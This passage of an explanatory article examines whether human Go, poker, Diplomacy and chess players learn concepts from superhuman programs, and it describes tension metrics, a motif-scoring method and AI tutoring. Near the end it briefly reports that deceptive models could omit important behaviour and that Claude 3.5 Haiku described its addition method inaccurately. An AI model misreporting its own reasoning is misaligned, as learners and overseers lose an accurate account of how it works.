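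The same review describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues that comes closer to having the control group the chess study lacked. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This suggests that the programs caused the improvement, although the players in the army may also have practiced less.

Shin and colleagues (2023) found that players' decisions improved as their moves became more novel. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a remarkable increase in opening innovation in games from 2018 to 2021, along with better moves. Go programs seem to have helped players abandon old habits.

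A player can make a move that is new to human play without having thought of it or understood it, by memorizing it from a program. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professionals now study the program's sequences. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence that human moves have matched the choices of a program like this much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions.

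Openings are the easiest part of the game to memorize because the same positions keep coming up. After a few dozen moves, nearly every game reaches a position that nobody has played before. A player who has only memorized a sequence should lose the benefit as soon as the opponent leaves it, but a player who has learned an idea should keep some of it. Researchers could measure this by comparing decisions players made before and after 2017, in positions where the opponent had just left a known sequence.

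The players have also learned only a small part of what the programs can do. No human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a gap of 1,285 points, the weaker player should win about one game in 1,600. Some of the gap comes from calculation rather than concepts, since a program can examine far more sequences of moves than a person can.

### Living with unsettled positions

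*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) looks for a change in style that memorized moves would not easily explain. It measures tension, meaning how far the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. The Go program KataGo estimates who will end up controlling each point. The researchers then repeatedly place an extra stone at random and record how the estimates change. They link two groups of stones if the estimates for both tend to change together, and the link is stronger when the groups are close to each other.

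The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which combines all the links into a single number. Two groups joined by a link of 0.3 have a tension of 0.3. Linking a third group to both at the same strength raises the tension to 0.6, because a change to any group now spreads to the other two.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals since 2016 leave more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, and the tension in their games is close to that of the program Leela Zero. Cerioli and colleagues attribute this to AI and connect the start of the rise with weaker programs that appeared around 2006. But the increase began about eight years before AlphaGo's match, and the study has no comparison group of professionals who did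 not use AI, so something else may have contributed.

The change doesn't seem to come from imitating where machines put their stones. A mixed group of tournament programs tended to play farther from the previous move, nearer the edge and less often in contact with the opponent's stones than people did. Modern professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. They may still have memorized openings that lead to tense positions, so this is only moderate evidence that they learned a general idea about when to leave a fight unfinished.

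Random moves produced the most tension for most of the game, and beginners' games had more of it than masters' games, so high tension does not by itself show skill. Error rates are more informative. In balanced positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middle game, while those of the tournament programs seemed to stay low. People may therefore have learned to enter complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the machines do.

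### Ideas that people understand and decline to use

Players sometimes understand a machine's idea and still hesitate to adopt it. Libratus, which beat leading poker professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a $100 pot, where a person might bet between $25 and $100. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Libratus's developer Noam Brown says that strong players had long ignored such large bets because they associated them with bad players. After losing to Libratus, these players started making them too, and large bets have become much more popular in high-stakes games.

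The professionals already knew about betting more than the pot, but they learned when it works, with which hands and how often. This seems closer to a change in judgement than to a new concept, as does learning that the shoulder hit can work on the fifth line.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, adopted only some of the strategies of Meta's program Diplodocus. In Diplomacy, players control European powers before the First World War. Diplodocus played a version without conversation, and as Germany it often built fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. It also gave up its home territory when attacked and moved to areas that were easier to hold. Zijlstra copied the retreat to safer areas, with good results. He suspects that the full German opening would improve his average, but he still doesn't play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game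 he would otherwise have done well in.

Zijlstra can describe the plan, predict when Diplodocus will follow it and explain why it works, so he understands it. But he gives more weight to the worst outcome than Diplodocus does. A program trained only to maximize its average score should choose an even chance of 100 points or nothing over a guaranteed 45, while many people would take the 45. Researchers who judged learning only by whether people adopt a strategy would mistake this difference in values for a limit on human understanding.

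### Scoring an explanation by new positions

You can't tell exactly which idea players have learned by watching them play. A written explanation is easier to check. Press and Golubev devised a method that scores explanations of chess moves by whether they hold in new positions. It works on motifs, which are features such as "the player to move is ahead in material". Each motif is a short computer program that returns true or false for any position.

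The method starts with a good move and a weaker alternative. The chess program Stockfish plays on from each, producing some positions where the player keeps the advantage and others where the player never had it. A language model sees four positions of each kind and has to find motifs that separate them. The researchers then test the motifs on eight new positions of each kind, and on eight "nearby negatives", which follow the good line until a later mistake loses the advantage.

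A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups. If it correctly classifies seven of the eight good positions, six of the eight bad ones and one of the eight nearby negatives, it scores 12.5 per cent. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true of a nearby negative. The pawn happened to be on d6 in that line of play and had little to do with why Black was better.

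Press and Golubev tested eight language models, which averaged between 3.1 and 17.3 per cent when asked directly. Claude Opus 5 proposed a motif that required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Claude Fable 5 proposed one that required the white queen on d1 and the black queen on a5. Both motifs fitted the examples the models had seen, but they also matched every nearby negative, so both scored zero.

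These scores are harsher than ordinary accuracies. Deciding each position by coin toss would average about 35 per cent, more than any of the models scored, because it would rarely get a whole group wrong. Real motifs often get whole groups wrong, since positions from the same line look alike. A low score therefore means that the model's motifs tend to miss the difference between the good positions and their near neighbours, but it is a poor measure of how often they are right overall.

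BinProp, a method for finding better motifs, has a language model propose one motif at a time and tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. It keeps motifs that are more common in the winning positions and don't overlap too much with those it already has. To explain a move, it picks motifs that are both generally useful and a good fit for that move. With BinProp, the models' averages rose to between 17.4 and 29.6 per cent, and Fable 5 went from the lowest score to the highest. Every model's score on Go also improved.

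Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which, and preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, which includes 50 per cent, so they may have had no real preference. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped them play better.

Press and Golubev don't claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning. Most are familiar, such as a lead in material or having both bishops when the opponent doesn't. One of the strangest motifs counts only the pieces on a block of central squares, but it is still easy to follow. A good motif could come entirely from human chess writing and still describe a move that Stockfish found through a calculation that doesn't use that concept.

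The scoring method could be more useful for testing people. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could write down the idea, and a programmer could turn it into a motif. If the motif held in new positions but failed on the nearby negatives, the grandmaster would have noticed something that often accompanies AlphaZero's concept but missed the concept itself. A puzzle score can't reveal this, because a rough version of an idea often leads to the right move.

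### Models as teachers

The four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves but couldn't ask it questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models teach people their concepts in conversation. The model would track what the learner knows and finds confusing, adjust its next explanation to fit, and offer help without being asked. The learner would in turn understand the model better.

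One of their examples is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and choose puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. It could introduce a concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", much like the new words for machine concepts that Hewitt and others have trained, and refine the player's understanding through questions and answers.

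Kim and colleagues report no experiment and acknowledge that one would be hard to run. The learner's replies help determine what the model says next, so each conversation goes differently, and researchers can't easily repeat a lesson or change one part of it. Language models could stand in for some learners, which would make experiments cheaper, but a model may not learn a concept from another model as a person would. Using a network as AlphaZero's student had the same weakness.

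They also say that the approach may not suit models that try to deceive their users, because a conversation can leave out important behaviour. An honest model could mislead a learner too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition, it described the textbook method instead of the one researchers had traced. A chess tutor might likewise replace AlphaZero's reason for a move with a familiar lesson about king safety. The player would find this easier to learn and might play better, without learning anything from the machine.

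This problem is easier to detect in games, where people can check what the tutor says against the program's moves and the game's result. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) calls games a rare example of machine discoveries shaping how people solve problems. In medicine or law, the right answer may take years to emerge, and experts may disagree about it even then. A learner in those fields could become very good at predicting the model's verdicts before anyone knew whether they were right.
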